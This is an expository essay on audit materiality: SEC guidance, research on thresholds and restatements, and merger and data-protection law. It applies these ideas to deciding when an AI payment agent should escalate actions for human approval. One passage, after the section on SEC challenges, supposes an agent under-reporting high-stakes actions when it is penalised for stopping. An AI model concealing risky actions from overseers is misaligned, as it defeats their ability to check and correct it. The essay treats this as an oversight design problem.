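Critics of the SEC's bulletin, among them lawyers who advise listed companies, argued that it had made a two-part test almost purely qualitative. Its nine broad factors give an auditor many ways to find that an error matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a trivial error has a 10% chance of triggering any one factor and that the factors are independent. The chance that it triggers at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The SEC staff never claimed that one factor is always enough, and the lower court in the Blackstone case decided that it wasn't. But a cautious auditor may not want to risk dismissing an error that triggers one.

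The prospect of being judged in hindsight makes the caution worse. An auditor must judge an error before investors hear about it, but a regulator or jury judges the auditor after the share price has moved. Companies rarely get into trouble for correcting too much when they restate their accounts (publish corrected versions of past figures). In 2007 about 1,000 of some 12,000 American public companies restated. Critics thought so many corrections made it hard for investors to pick out the serious ones, much as the Supreme Court had feared in 1976. Restating is also expensive, and a company that delays its reports to restate may break the terms of its loans.

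The number of restatements is weak evidence against the bulletin, because many companies in those years were correcting long-standing mistakes in accounting for leases and stock options. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. More than twenty years after the bulletin, the law firm Akin Gump observed in *Coming to Terms with Materiality Judgments for SEC Financial Statements* (2022) that repeated attention from the SEC and the courts had not necessarily produced the clarity markets wanted. Two competent auditors can apply the nine factors to the same error and disagree, and neither can prove the other wrong by calculation.

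The critics wanted the SEC to confine the bulletin to the question in its opening case, whether an error that looks small can still matter, and to stop treating it as a general guide to materiality. They generally did not want to go back to relying on 5% alone, and some accepted that a single dollar can be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

The SEC's current leadership shares the concern about excessive disclosure. JD Supra's *What Public Companies Should Know About SEC “Coming Attractions”* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, called for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation and for disclosure rules built on financial materiality. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures* (2026) reports that the following month its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, told lawyers that companies need to give only "material" details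 of their income taxes, even where the amounts exceed the numerical thresholds in a 2023 accounting rule. Hohl used judgement to excuse companies from a numerical rule, whereas the 1999 bulletin used it to catch errors that such a rule would miss.

Other recent measures include SEC proposals to drop the climate disclosure rules and to let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter (Crowe, *Q2 2026 Accounting and Financial Reporting Developments*, 2026). In December 2026 the PCAOB's staff issued guidance on how auditors should track the errors they find, but Jha (2026), in *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements*, describes it as help with applying the existing standards.

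### Can qualitative factors excuse a large error?

An SEC advisory committee argued in 2008 that if qualitative factors can make a small error material, they should also be able to make a large one immaterial. It proposed guidance to that effect, with each case judged from a reasonable investor's point of view. It also proposed that companies should not always have to reissue old accounts to correct errors that no longer matter to current investors, and that regulators should respect professional judgements made carefully and in good faith.

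Some cases support the committee. In the year of the warehouse fire, a $6,000 error would be 10% of the firm's pre-tax income, twice the usual limit, but only because income had temporarily collapsed.

However, companies have strong reasons to find such arguments. *Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022), by the SEC's acting chief accountant, addresses them. If a company's published accounts contain a material error, the company must reissue them, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. That can force executives to give back bonuses and expose the company to lawsuits. If the error was immaterial to the old accounts but would distort the current ones, the company can revise the earlier figures in its next report. This "little r" restatement attracts much less attention. "Little r" restatements rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020.

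Munter acknowledges that some people attribute this to better controls and better audits, which would leave fewer serious errors to correct. But his staff had also seen analyses that appeared biased towards finding errors immaterial. Some companies had argued that whole sections of their accounts were irrelevant to investors, so no error in them could ever be material. Hood (2026) reports in *Financial restatements drop 18%* that the total number of restatements fell by 18% in 2025. That total can't show which explanation is right, because it would fall whether companies were making fewer mistakes or judging more of them immaterial.

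Munter did not rule out that qualitative factors could excuse a large error, but he said this becomes harder as the error grows, and that companies can't simply apply the nine factors in reverse by treating their absence as an excuse. His reasoning is sound. Suppose the firm overstates its income by $300,000, or 15%, and the error triggers no bonus, breaks no loan agreement and hides no crime. The auditor has found no additional reason to worry, but income is still overstated by $300,000. Munter also rejected the argument that an error is immaterial because it was unintentional. A deliberate error is evidence that managers thought the amount mattered, but a lack of intent is not evidence of whether investors would care.

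The same asymmetry applies to the payment agent. The signed contract for the $40,000 machine does not justify exempting that payment from approval, because it makes a mistake less likely without reducing the loss if one occurs. An exemption would require something that reduces the loss, such as a bank's binding promise to refund misdirected payments.

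## What has research found that percentage rules miss?

Court cases and SEC statements show how people judged individual errors. Researchers have examined thousands of such judgements and found problems with both percentage rules and the discretion meant to compensate for them. Some errors far below 5% of income matter, while managers often describe errors far above 5% as immaterial. Most of this evidence is correlational, because researchers cannot randomly assign errors or thresholds to real companies.

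### The thresholds auditors choose

American auditors do not have to publish their materiality thresholds, but the PCAOB sees them when it inspects audits. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) analyses the thresholds that the eight largest firms reported to the PCAOB for 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies from 2005 to 2015.

The most common choice was 5% of pre-tax income, but thresholds varied widely because auditors started from different figures, adjusted them in different ways and applied different percentages. Income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts. Much of that probably reflects size alone, since much larger companies will have higher thresholds under almost any rule. The more revealing finding is that the importance of each figure changed with the company's circumstances, such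 as its financial performance.

For example, an auditor of the low-margin wholesaler could calculate a threshold of $12,000 from its profit or $120,000 from its revenue. An auditor who gave weight to both might settle on $50,000, which matches neither rule.

Choudhary and colleagues then measured how strict or loose each threshold was by where it fell within a normal range for that kind of client. The audit firms' manuals allow thresholds of roughly 3% to 10% of pre-tax income, which would be $60,000 to $200,000 for the firm with the payment agent. On that simplified scale, $65,000 would be a strict threshold and $190,000 a loose one.

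Auditors who set looser thresholds spent fewer hours on the audit, charged lower fees, and proposed smaller corrections to the accounts. Companies whose auditors set the loosest thresholds were also more likely to restate their accounts later. Eller College of Management's *Eller Accounting Professor Interviewed on Materiality and Financial Reporting*, from the business school where Choudhary teaches, puts the increase at nearly six percentage points, in a sample where 3% of companies restated. That suggests about nine restatements per 100 audits instead of three.

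These are correlations, and auditors might have had good reasons for choosing loose thresholds. If they chose them mainly for companies with clean accounts, that would explain the smaller corrections, but those companies should then have restated less often, and they actually restated more often. A careless auditor might both set a loose threshold and test badly, and then a stricter number alone would not fix the audit. The PCAOB also picks audits to inspect partly because they look risky, which could bias the results. Choudhary and colleagues tested for this bias and found little cause for concern, though they could not rule it out.

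British auditors publish their thresholds, so researchers can see how often auditors adjust the benchmark. Hallman and colleagues, as reported by Dwyer and colleagues, found that 61% of UK audits used an adjusted benchmark, such as profit before restructuring costs. The adjustment raised the threshold 88% of the time. This does not prove that auditors wanted a higher threshold, because unusual costs may be more common than unusual gains. But Hallman and colleagues also found that auditors were more likely to use an adjusted benchmark when it reduced their work on complex estimates.

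Dwyer and colleagues' own results complicate this suspicion. In their sample of 328 large companies, audits with adjusted benchmarks cost more, which they interpret as a sign of extra work on unusual events. Audits that used assets as the benchmark cost less. Fees are an imperfect measure of work because auditors also charge more for risk. An auditor could also spend extra hours on a restructuring while doing less on everything else.

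In a recent review of the field, Litlabø and colleagues find that pre-tax income is still the most common benchmark, though auditors often adjust it, and that lower thresholds lead to more effort and better audits. The effect on effort is plausible because a lower threshold requires a larger sample. The evidence that lower thresholds improve the accounts is less direct. In the American data, restatements were more common only when thresholds were at their loosest, so there may be little to gain from making an ordinary threshold stricter.

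### What falls below the percentage

A company about to miss analysts' forecasts may need only a small change in its accounts to meet them. *Qualitative audit materiality and earnings management* (2013) examines whether auditors allow such changes when they are below the usual percentage thresholds. The study uses tax expense, which depends partly on managers' estimates. Companies that would otherwise have missed the forecast were more likely to reduce their tax expense when the reduction was below those thresholds.

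The payment firm could hide a $15,000 shortfall this way by reducing its estimated tax by $20,000, well below its auditor's threshold. Managers' motives in the study are inferred from the pattern, so some of the reductions may have been honest revisions. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if managers knew roughly how much they could change without their auditors objecting.

Managers sometimes refuse to make a correction that the auditor proposes, which is called waiving the adjustment. In a large sample of inspected audits, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found that waived adjustments were linked to managers' incentives to reach earnings targets and to material misstatements in the accounts (*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, 2022). The following year, these companies' auditors worked more hours, charged higher fees and proposed larger adjustments.

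Waiving an adjustment may not have caused the later trouble, since a company with weak bookkeeping will produce more errors every year whether or not it corrects them. The correlation is still useful for deciding which errors to look into, because a refusal to correct a small error is a warning about the company.

Small errors can be a warning even when managers do correct them. In *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (2021), the same three researchers studied 3,559 corrections of errors that managers had judged immaterial, made between October 2008 and December 2015. They report that these corrections predicted further errors, both immaterial and material. The corrections also predicted letters from the SEC and disclosures of serious weaknesses in a company's controls. Share prices fell modestly after the corrections, and fell more if the correction reduced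 income or involved several problems.

The frequency of such corrections rose from 4% to more than 10% over the period, while that of material corrections fell from 3.2% to 1.5%, according to Eller College of Management's *New Research from the Eller College Shows Immaterial Errors Point to Control Deficiencies* (2021). The researchers think this pattern fits managers catching minor problems before they become serious. It would also fit managers relabelling material errors as immaterial, as would the growing share of "little r" restatements.

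A percentage rule measures the amount of an error, which may be the least important thing about it. Suppose the payment agent pays a $12 courier bill twice. The loss is trivial, but the duplicate shows that the agent does not reliably check whether it has already paid an invoice, and next month the invoice could be for $450. If the firm ignored every error below some amount without asking what caused it, it would miss that warning. The firm does not have to escalate every $12 payment to avoid this, because someone can investigate the cause of an error afterwards.

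Companies themselves often treat small amounts as important. Accounts contain many estimates, such as how much customers will fail to pay. American rules require a company to disclose a change in an estimate if the effect is material. If the payment firm had expected $60,000 of unpaid bills and now expects $20,000, its income rises by $40,000, or 2%. Paik, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Materiality Thresholds*, collected 4,335 such disclosures by 2,050 companies from 2006 to 2016 and compared the changes with three common thresholds: 5% of pre-tax income, 0.5% of assets and 0.5% of sales. On average, about 60% of the changes fell below the threshold.

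The smallest changes were the most common among the disclosures, apart from a group that pooled the very large changes. If companies were simply applying a 5% rule, few disclosures would be much smaller than 5%. Paik and colleagues conclude that qualitative factors played a predominant role in the small disclosures.

That conclusion may go too far. The sample contains only changes that companies disclosed, so it cannot show how many small ones went undisclosed. Some companies may also have disclosed more than the rules required, since revising a forecast is less embarrassing than admitting a mistake and 57% of the changes increased income. Earlier research summarised by Paik and colleagues found that when companies had to admit errors in accounting for leases in 2004 and 2005, the restated amounts clustered around 5% of earnings. Even then, about a third were smaller. Companies seem readier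 to treat a small amount as important when disclosing it does them little harm.

### What companies explain away

Managers have a reason to argue that an error doesn't matter when admitting that it does would be expensive. Their arguments are usually private, but the SEC sometimes asks a company in writing how it decided that an error was immaterial, and later publishes the correspondence. Acito and colleagues studied these explanations to see how managers reason.

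The study began with 2,748 errors that companies had disclosed as immaterial between 2009 and 2015. The SEC asked for an explanation of 116 of them, about 4%. Eight companies obtained confidential treatment for their answers, which left 108 cases. A typical explanation was five to ten pages long and compared the error with several benchmarks.

Sara Lee, the food company, was one of the 108. In 2009 it corrected errors from earlier periods, mostly in its taxes, which reduced that year's net income by $12 million. The SEC asked why it considered the errors immaterial, and the company sent a 13-page reply. By its own figures, the errors exceeded 5% of net income in several periods. It concluded that they still would not have changed a reasonable person's judgement, and the SEC asked no further questions.

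Sara Lee was not unusual. Among the 76 explanations that compared the error with earnings, half reported that it had misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more. Three quarters reported an effect of at least 7.9%. Measured against other figures, the errors looked much smaller:

| Benchmark | Explanations that used it | Median of the largest effect reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earnings | 76 | 23.7% |
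| The particular line in the accounts that was wrong | 76 | 5.0% |
| Shareholders' equity | 24 | 1.1% |
| Revenue | 24 | 0.95% |
| Total assets | 27 | 0.6% |

The rows show how much leeway managers gain by choosing the scale. Because each row covers a different group of companies, the rows can't be used to compare one error across every scale. Some managers applied a 5% limit to assets, revenue or equity, as though 5% meant the same thing on each. Acito and colleagues calculated that for the median company in their sample, 5% of earnings was $3 million and 5% of assets was $84 million.

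Albany International, an industrial manufacturer, acknowledged that its error exceeded 10% of net income, but argued that investors paid more attention to adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items). The error was less than 3% of adjusted EBITDA. However, the company also said that correcting the error did not change adjusted EBITDA at all. The smaller percentage therefore compared the error with a figure it had never affected, and did not measure how wrong net income was. Albany's stronger argument was that its investors cared little about net income, but no percentage could establish that.

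The 23.7% figure needs care because it is based on the largest effect each company reported, often for a single quarter. At the payment firm, a $60,000 error would be 3% of annual income and 12% of an average quarter's income, but 60% of income in a quarter when the firm earned only $100,000. The sample also leans towards hard cases, because the SEC was more likely to ask about large errors and errors with several causes. The errors it asked about averaged 4.6% of annual earnings, compared with 2.9% for the others.

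Acito and colleagues therefore also looked at the wider set of disclosed errors. When companies corrected an error entirely in the current year, it exceeded 5% of that year's earnings 12.6% of the time. When they revised earlier years instead, the errors exceeded 5% of earnings in 25.9% of those years. Excluding years with unusually low or break-even earnings, the figures were 1.9% and 12.2%. So large errors that companies call immaterial are much less common outside the SEC's sample, but they do exist, mostly in accounts that investors have already received.

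A partner at one of the four largest audit firms confirmed that auditors are more lenient about past years, and said one reason is that the SEC wants fewer formal restatements. The 5% limit seems to hold better before a company publishes its figures. This may be a reason to ask a person about an agent's action before the agent takes it. Someone deciding whether a payment should go out has no earlier decision to defend, unlike someone deciding whether to admit that it was a mistake.

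Managers mostly disclosed the large percentages and then argued about what the figures meant. Acito and colleagues calculated the effect of errors on 154 quarters and years and checked which of these periods the companies had left out of their explanations. Errors exceeded 5% of earnings about as often in the periods the companies left out as in those they included.

Companies used the SEC's nine qualitative factors unevenly. In 52% of cases the company discussed all nine, and in 10% it discussed none. About 40% conceded that at least one factor applied but still judged the error immaterial. Most of these concessions were that the item could be measured precisely, which is true of many ordinary errors and is perhaps the easiest factor to concede. Companies also left out that factor most often. Eight companies conceded that the error had increased managers' pay, which is harder to dismiss.

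Conceding a factor does not prove a company wrong, because the factors are not added up into a score. But 82% of companies also raised considerations of their own. Some noted that the share price had not moved or that the auditor agreed with them. Others argued that the error was "not pervasive" or that they had made it consistently. Munter reports that companies have also defended errors by saying that others had made the same ones. With so many arguments available, a manager who wants to judge an error immaterial can usually find one to justify it.

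### The claim that income was unusually low

In 31% of cases, companies defended a large percentage by arguing that the benchmark was abnormally small. This can be a good argument. For example, Viavi Solutions, a technology company, had an error equal to 5.7% of its net loss for 2007. A one-off gain of $29.0 million from selling investments had roughly halved that loss, which would otherwise have been $55.3 million. The error was 2.7% of the larger figure.

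Acito and colleagues found that unusually low or break-even earnings could explain only about half of the periods in which an error exceeded 5%.

They also tested the claims directly. Companies had described the benchmark as abnormally low in 69 quarters and years. For each, the researchers divided its size by the average over the previous three years:

relative size = benchmark in the "low" period ÷ average benchmark over the previous three years

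Suppose the payment firm had earned an average of $2 million a year. If the warehouse fire cut that to $60,000, dividing the year's earnings by the average would give 0.03, and the firm's claim that the year was abnormally low would be plainly true. If it earned $2.2 million, the result would be 1.1, and the same claim would be hard to take seriously.

In 15 of the 69 periods, the supposedly low figure was at least as large as the average. Three of those companies were close to breaking even, which is a recognised reason to distrust the percentage. That left 12 suspect claims, or 17% of the 69. When the researchers instead compared each period with the ones just before and after it, they found 18 suspect claims, or 26%. The SEC did not challenge any claims of this kind.

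So at least 74% of the claims passed the test. Banning the argument would have punished companies whose income really had collapsed, and dividing one number by another would have caught most of the bad claims. An exception is much harder to abuse if a rule defines "abnormally low" beforehand and specifies which years to compare.

### How often the SEC objected

The SEC challenged 17 of the 108 explanations, or about 16%. In ten cases it asked for a fuller analysis, and in seven it disagreed that the error was immaterial. It eventually accepted the company's conclusion in four of those seven. The other three involved errors of 59%, 93% and 222% of the relevant figure, although the SEC did not object to errors of similar size at many other companies.

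The SEC asked two of the three companies to file a formal notice warning investors not to rely on the old accounts. One did, but the other refused and labelled its accounts "revised" rather than "restated". The SEC took no further action.

Weak enforcement could explain this, but Acito and colleagues suggest that the SEC may instead have found the arguments convincing or wanted to keep formal restatements for the clearest cases. The letters don't show which of these is right. The companies also knew that a regulator would read their explanations, so these may be more careful than their original reasoning.

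The SEC was more likely to challenge a company that had admitted that one of the nine factors applied. This result is tentative because there were only 17 challenges, but it suggests that a manager who reads the published letters could learn that it is safer to say less. A firm that relies on an AI agent to report why its own action might be high-stakes should expect a similar problem if the agent's training or instructions penalise it for stopping. The firm would do better to check a sample of the actions that the agent did not report.

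### When the judge has something to lose

Many companies have clawback rules, which let them take back executives' bonuses after a material restatement. The rules that Rachel Thompson of the University of Texas at El Paso studied did not apply to revisions, also called "little r" restatements (*Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019).

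Thompson found that 45% of the revisions in her sample met at least one qualitative test of materiality or exceeded one of the usual percentages. Some of these may still have been labelled correctly, because a harmless error can easily meet one of so many tests. But investors seemed to see a difference, as share prices fell further for these revisions than for the rest in the month of the announcement, though there was no clear gap over three days. Once Thompson accounted for the materiality tests that each error met, she found no significant difference in returns between companies that had revised their accounts and companies that had formally restated them.

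Among companies whose errors met at least one test, 70.1% of those with clawback rules chose a revision, compared with 26.8% of those without. Companies that adopt such rules may differ in other ways, so this gap alone does not show that executives were protecting their bonuses. That explanation is more likely because the link between clawback rules and revisions was stronger when errors met fewer tests, which gave managers more room to argue, and when more of the chief executive's pay depended on results.

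The clawback rules may well have made managers more careful about errors, but they also gave managers a reason to avoid calling errors "material". An organisation that attaches a heavy penalty to a label should not let the people who would face the penalty choose the label.

Audit committees and auditors can restrain managers. Keune and Johnstone (2012), in *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, found that audit committees with more financial expertise were less likely to let managers leave material misstatements uncorrected. Auditors were also less likely to allow it as their fees rose, which is some evidence against the worry that high fees make auditors lenient. These findings are also correlations, and companies that appoint expert committees may already have more careful managers.

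The finance department that supervises the payment agent could face the same conflict. If its manager gets a bonus for paying suppliers quickly, the manager has a reason to avoid escalations by deciding that this month's large invoices are exceptional and need no approval. The $500 limit would remain in the software, but more and more payments would be exempt from it. Someone without a stake in payment speed should approve those exceptions, and the firm should keep a record of them to check later how many were justified.

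## What should an agent's action be measured against, and whose loss counts?

Unlike an auditor's threshold, the payment agent's $500 limit isn't based on a benchmark. The same action can look trivial or severe depending on which benchmark the firm compares it with.

### The choice of benchmark

Suppose the agent is about to pay $400 to a self-employed cleaner from a maintenance budget of $10,000 a month. The payment is 4% of that budget, 0.04% of the firm's monthly revenue of $1,000,000, and 80% of the $500 the cleaner has in the bank. If the firm escalated every payment above 1% of the benchmark, it would check this one if the benchmark were the budget or the cleaner's bank balance, but not if it were revenue.

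As in the Blackstone case, all the percentages are correct, and each is useful to different people. A manager can use the first to check whether the month's spending plan will hold. The firm's owners can use the second to estimate whether they would notice the loss. The third matters to the cleaner, who may struggle to pay rent if the money goes to the wrong account.

A limit based on the firm's own figures also grows with the firm. At 0.04% of monthly revenue, the limit for a company that takes in $1 billion a month would be $400,000. The company could absorb a mistake of that size, but a small supplier might not be able to. A percentage limit can also become far too strict when its benchmark shrinks, as 5% of income did after the warehouse fire. If only $100 remains in the maintenance budget on the last day of the month, a $6 box of light bulbs would exceed a limit of 5% of the remaining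 budget.

A fixed sum has neither problem, but the firm still has to decide which amount to compare with it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin without approval if the new fare is at most $200 more than the old one. Replacing an $1,800 ticket with a $1,900 one therefore counts as a $100 action, which makes sense because the company had already accepted most of the cost. But if the agent bought a ticket for the wrong day, the company could lose the whole $1,900. Armesto and Kolb avoid this by letting the agent place only a releasable hold on the fare and leaving the purchase to a person.

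### Measures other than money

Many actions move no money at all. For these, the firm could count the records or people affected, work out what share of a system the agent would change, or estimate the time or cost of undoing the action. All of these measures, money included, rank some actions badly:

| Measure | Low on this measure, but possibly serious | High on this measure, but possibly harmless |
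|---|---|---|
| Money moved | Changing a supplier's bank details | Moving $50,000 between two of the firm's own accounts |
| Share of a budget | Paying a forged $4,000 invoice from a $1 million budget | Spending $90 on stationery when the budget has $100 left |
| Number of records | Sending one employee's medical note to the whole office | Correcting the capital letters in 3,000 product names |
| Share of a system changed | Raising the agent's payment limit by editing one line in 10,000 | Changing the spacing of every line in a program |
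| Time or cost to undo | Switching off fraud alerts, which takes one click to reverse | Posting a birthday card, which nobody can call back |

Counting people is usually better than counting records. A clinic may keep 40 records about one patient, while a mailing list has one record for each person on it. The number of people affected also matters more than the percentage. If an agent publishes the home addresses of 50 customers, each of them faces the same danger whether the firm has 100 customers or 100,000. Auditors have reason to use percentages because investors share a company's losses, so a $50,000 loss hurts each investor less when the company is large. That reason doesn't apply to the customers, because they don't share a single loss.

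A head count still gives every effect on a person equal weight. An email with a spelling mistake might reach 3,000 customers and harm none of them, while the medical note concerns one employee and could do lasting damage. The firm therefore needs to estimate how much the action would harm each person.

The share of a system that an agent changes is a weaker guide to the stakes, because some parts control many others. Asking what depends on the changed part is more useful. A supplier's bank details may be one entry among thousands in the firm's records, but payments worth $3,000 a month depend on them.

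The cost of undoing an action comes closest to measuring harm directly, provided the firm also counts what happens in the meantime:

loss = cost of undoing the action + harm before anyone notices + harm that nobody can undo

Suppose the agent overwrites the prices of 3,000 products, and a technician can restore them from a backup for $80. If someone notices at once, the loss is $80. If nobody notices for two days and the firm undercharges 100 customers by $15 each, the loss is $1,580. When an action is irreversible, the last term can be the largest.

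The firm can then use the other measures to estimate this loss, so it doesn't have to choose one of them as the benchmark. For example, the number of customers and the value of the payments that depend on a bank account both help the firm estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

### Outcomes that are only possible

The loss from an agent's action may never happen. American securities law has a way of judging uncertain future events. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) concerned a merger that two companies discussed for two years before agreeing to it.

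In September 1976, Combustion Engineering began talking to Basic, a company that made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing that Basic's false statements had held the price down.

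Basic wanted the Court to rule that merger talks become material only when the companies agree on the price and structure of the deal. That would have been an easy rule for managers to follow. Supporters of the rule also argued that news of early talks could mislead investors, since many such talks collapse. The Court replied that investors can understand that a deal might fail. It added that any rule that makes one fact decisive will cover too much or too little.

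The Court instead adopted a test from an earlier case, which judges whether an uncertain event is material by balancing its probability against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Evidence of probability might include board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the companies' leaders. Magnitude depends on facts such as the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. The Court agreed with an earlier judge that a merger in which a small company would be bought out can become material sooner than a lesser deal, because it would in effect end that company. This holds even though most early merger talks fail.

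NYU Law's encyclopedia entry *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the Court's test as probability "multiplied by" magnitude. The Court wrote of balancing and gave no formula, and the two methods can lead to different answers. If we multiply, a 10% chance of a merger that adds $20 to the share price matters exactly as much as a certain gain of $2. A court that balances probability against magnitude can give the merger more weight because it would end the company.

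The Court was deciding which facts a company may not misstate, whereas the payment firm has to decide which actions are worth having a person check. Multiplying is a good start for that decision, because it lets the firm compare the harm a check would prevent with the cost of the check.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Let *d* be the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops, and *c* the cost of one review. If nobody checks the action, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If someone does, the firm pays for the review and still suffers the bad actions that the reviewer misses:

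expected cost with a check = *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*

The check is worthwhile when this comes to less than *p* × *L*. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

escalate when *d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $5, including the reviewer's time and the delay, 1% of payments are wrong, and the reviewer catches every bad one. The line is then at a loss of $5 ÷ 0.01 = $500. This happens to be the firm's existing limit, so $500 would be a sensible figure if all these assumptions held and a bad payment always cost the firm its full amount. Other assumptions move the line a long way:

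| Chance that an action is wrong | Line if the reviewer stops every bad action | Line if the reviewer stops half of them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $500 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $50 | $100 |

A less careful reviewer should check fewer payments. If checks stop only half of the bad payments, each check is worth half as much as if they stopped them all, so the firm should either run fewer checks or improve them.

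The stakes of an action are still *L* alone. The chance of error only determines how high the stakes must be to justify a check. *L* is often very different from the invoice amount. If the agent pays a trusted supplier's $800 invoice twice, the supplier will probably return the extra $800 after an email or two, and the mistake might cost the firm $40. If 1% of such payments are wrong, the expected loss is 40 cents per payment, so a $5 check isn't worth it, even though the payment exceeds $500.

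A change to a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it could cost the firm $3,000 if a fraudster asked for it and nobody noticed for a month. If 1% of such requests are fraudulent, the expected loss is $30 and the firm should check. A rule based on losses therefore catches the change that every payment limit missed, without sending all 2,000 payments to a person.

The firm can also turn the rule round to see how sure the agent needs to be before it acts alone:

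required confidence = 1 − *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

If the reviewer is perfect and a review costs $5, the agent would need to be 99% sure of an action that could lose $500, and 99.9% sure of one that could lose $5,000. Armesto and Kolb propose a similar rule as a framework for research, without testing it on a working system. They give each action a "severity or materiality score", and the higher the score, the more confident the agent must be that the action fits the task, the evidence, the procedure and its authority. Their definition does not specify how to calculate the score or how quickly the required confidence should rise. The break-even rule specifies both, but only for harms that the firm can express in money.

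### What the rule leaves out

The firm rarely knows *p*. For the $40,000 machine, the rule calls for a check if the chance of error is above $5 ÷ $40,000, or one in 8,000. To skip the check, the firm needs good evidence that the chance is lower, but not an exact figure. If one payment in 8,000 were wrong, the firm would still have about a 5% chance of making 24,000 payments without an error. So even a year without errors would only just support letting the agent pay for the machine without a check, and only if the year's other payments were a fair guide to this one. Most of them were for a few hundred dollars, and a fraudster has far more reason to interfere with a payment of $40,000. When the evidence is this weak, the firm should escalate.

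Rare disasters pose a separate difficulty, even if the firm knows every probability exactly. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $20 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $20,000 both have an expected loss of $2,000, so the rule treats them alike. But the firm earns $2 million a year, so it could pay for the $20,000 mistake, while the larger loss would bankrupt it. For the same reason, the Supreme Court gave extra weight to a merger that would end a small company. The firm could set a ceiling on *L*, above which the agent always asks, however unlikely a mistake seems. A percentage of the firm's own resources is a good benchmark for that ceiling, because the ceiling should reflect how large a loss the firm could survive.

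Reviewers also refuse some actions that were fine. Suppose they refuse a share *f* of good payments, and each refusal costs the firm an amount *B* in late fees and lost discounts. The rule becomes:

escalate when *d* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *B*

If reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of good payments, at a cost of $100 each, the average check costs $1.98 more and the line rises from $500 to $698. A check also costs more when other questions are waiting for the same reviewer.

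Some harms have no agreed price, such as the embarrassment of an employee whose colleagues have all read her medical note. The rule is still useful here because the firm doesn't have to put an exact value on the harm. If a review costs $5 and the chance of error is 1%, the firm only has to decide whether the harm would be worse than losing $500. Few people would doubt that exposing the medical note is worse. The comparison is much harder for milder harms, such as sending a customer's order history to the wrong department, and managers might reasonably disagree about them.

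### Whose loss counts

The break-even rule doesn't specify whose loss belongs in *L*. Suppose the agent sends the cleaner's $400 to the wrong account. If the firm sends the payment again, it loses $400 and she waits a few days. If the firm insists that it has already paid, it loses nothing and she is $400 short. If a firm counted only its own losses, then the more often it left other people to bear the losses from its mistakes, the less reason it would have to check its payments.

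Auditors mostly avoid having to decide whose loss counts because investors and lenders, despite their different interests, all want to know how the company is doing. An AI agent affects its user, the organisation that deploys it, and outsiders who never agreed to deal with it. Say a salesperson asks an agent to email a discount offer to 3,000 customers. If the agent types 90% instead of 9%, the salesperson may be embarrassed, but the firm could have to honour the price. If the agent makes every address visible to all the recipients, the customers lose some privacy.

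The firm should add these losses together for the break-even rule. But a loss that is serious for one person can be hard to see in a total, so it is safer to also consider each party separately and escalate if the harm would be serious for any of them. The cleaner's payment may then need a check, even though the firm would hardly notice the $400.

The agent doesn't know how much the cleaner has in the bank, and the firm shouldn't try to find out. But the firm could ask what losing $400 for a month would mean to a typical self-employed supplier, just as an auditor considers a reasonable investor. It could then set a lower limit for payments to such suppliers than for other payments. Auditors similarly set a lower materiality level for directors' pay.

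Accountants have had to decide whose interests count when companies report on sustainability matters such as pollution and working conditions. Under single materiality, an issue matters if it is likely to affect the company's finances. The International Sustainability Standards Board leans towards this approach. European Union regulators prefer double materiality, which also covers the company's effects on the outside world (Huq and Mohammadrezaei, 2025, a review of 39 articles). Suppose a factory takes so much water from a river that wells run dry in a village downstream. If the water is cheap and nobody can sue, the issue may be immaterial under single materiality, but it is material under double materiality.

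People used to the single approach may find it hard to weigh harm outside the company in its own right. Huq and Mohammadrezaei describe an experiment by Moroney and Trotman in which 82 auditors from large firms judged the materiality of financial and water disclosures. The auditors treated the two kinds differently, and the gap was wider when there was no risk that the company would breach a contract. One possible explanation is that auditors treat an environmental problem more like a financial one when the company itself could lose from it.

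The review also cites evidence that some companies claim to follow double materiality but do so inconsistently, and it finds that researchers developed most measures of materiality without involving the people affected. One method, by Hsu and colleagues, multiplies three scores for each issue: the percentage of stakeholders concerned, how concerned they are, and the effect on the company's strategic communication. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 10. An issue that gravely worries a few villagers might get 1 × 10 × 5 = 50, while one that slightly bothers nearly everyone gets 9 × 3 × 5 = 135. The third score further disadvantages the villagers because it depends on the company's interests, not theirs. A firm that scored its agent's actions this way would give too little weight to severe harm to a few people and too much to its own interests.

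### Decisions that significantly affect a person

European data protection law considers how a decision affects the person subject to it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making?*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes the full text. The size of the organisation is not part of this test. If an agent wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant, the applicant could lose a year's salary, while a firm with 60 other applicants to choose from may lose almost nothing.

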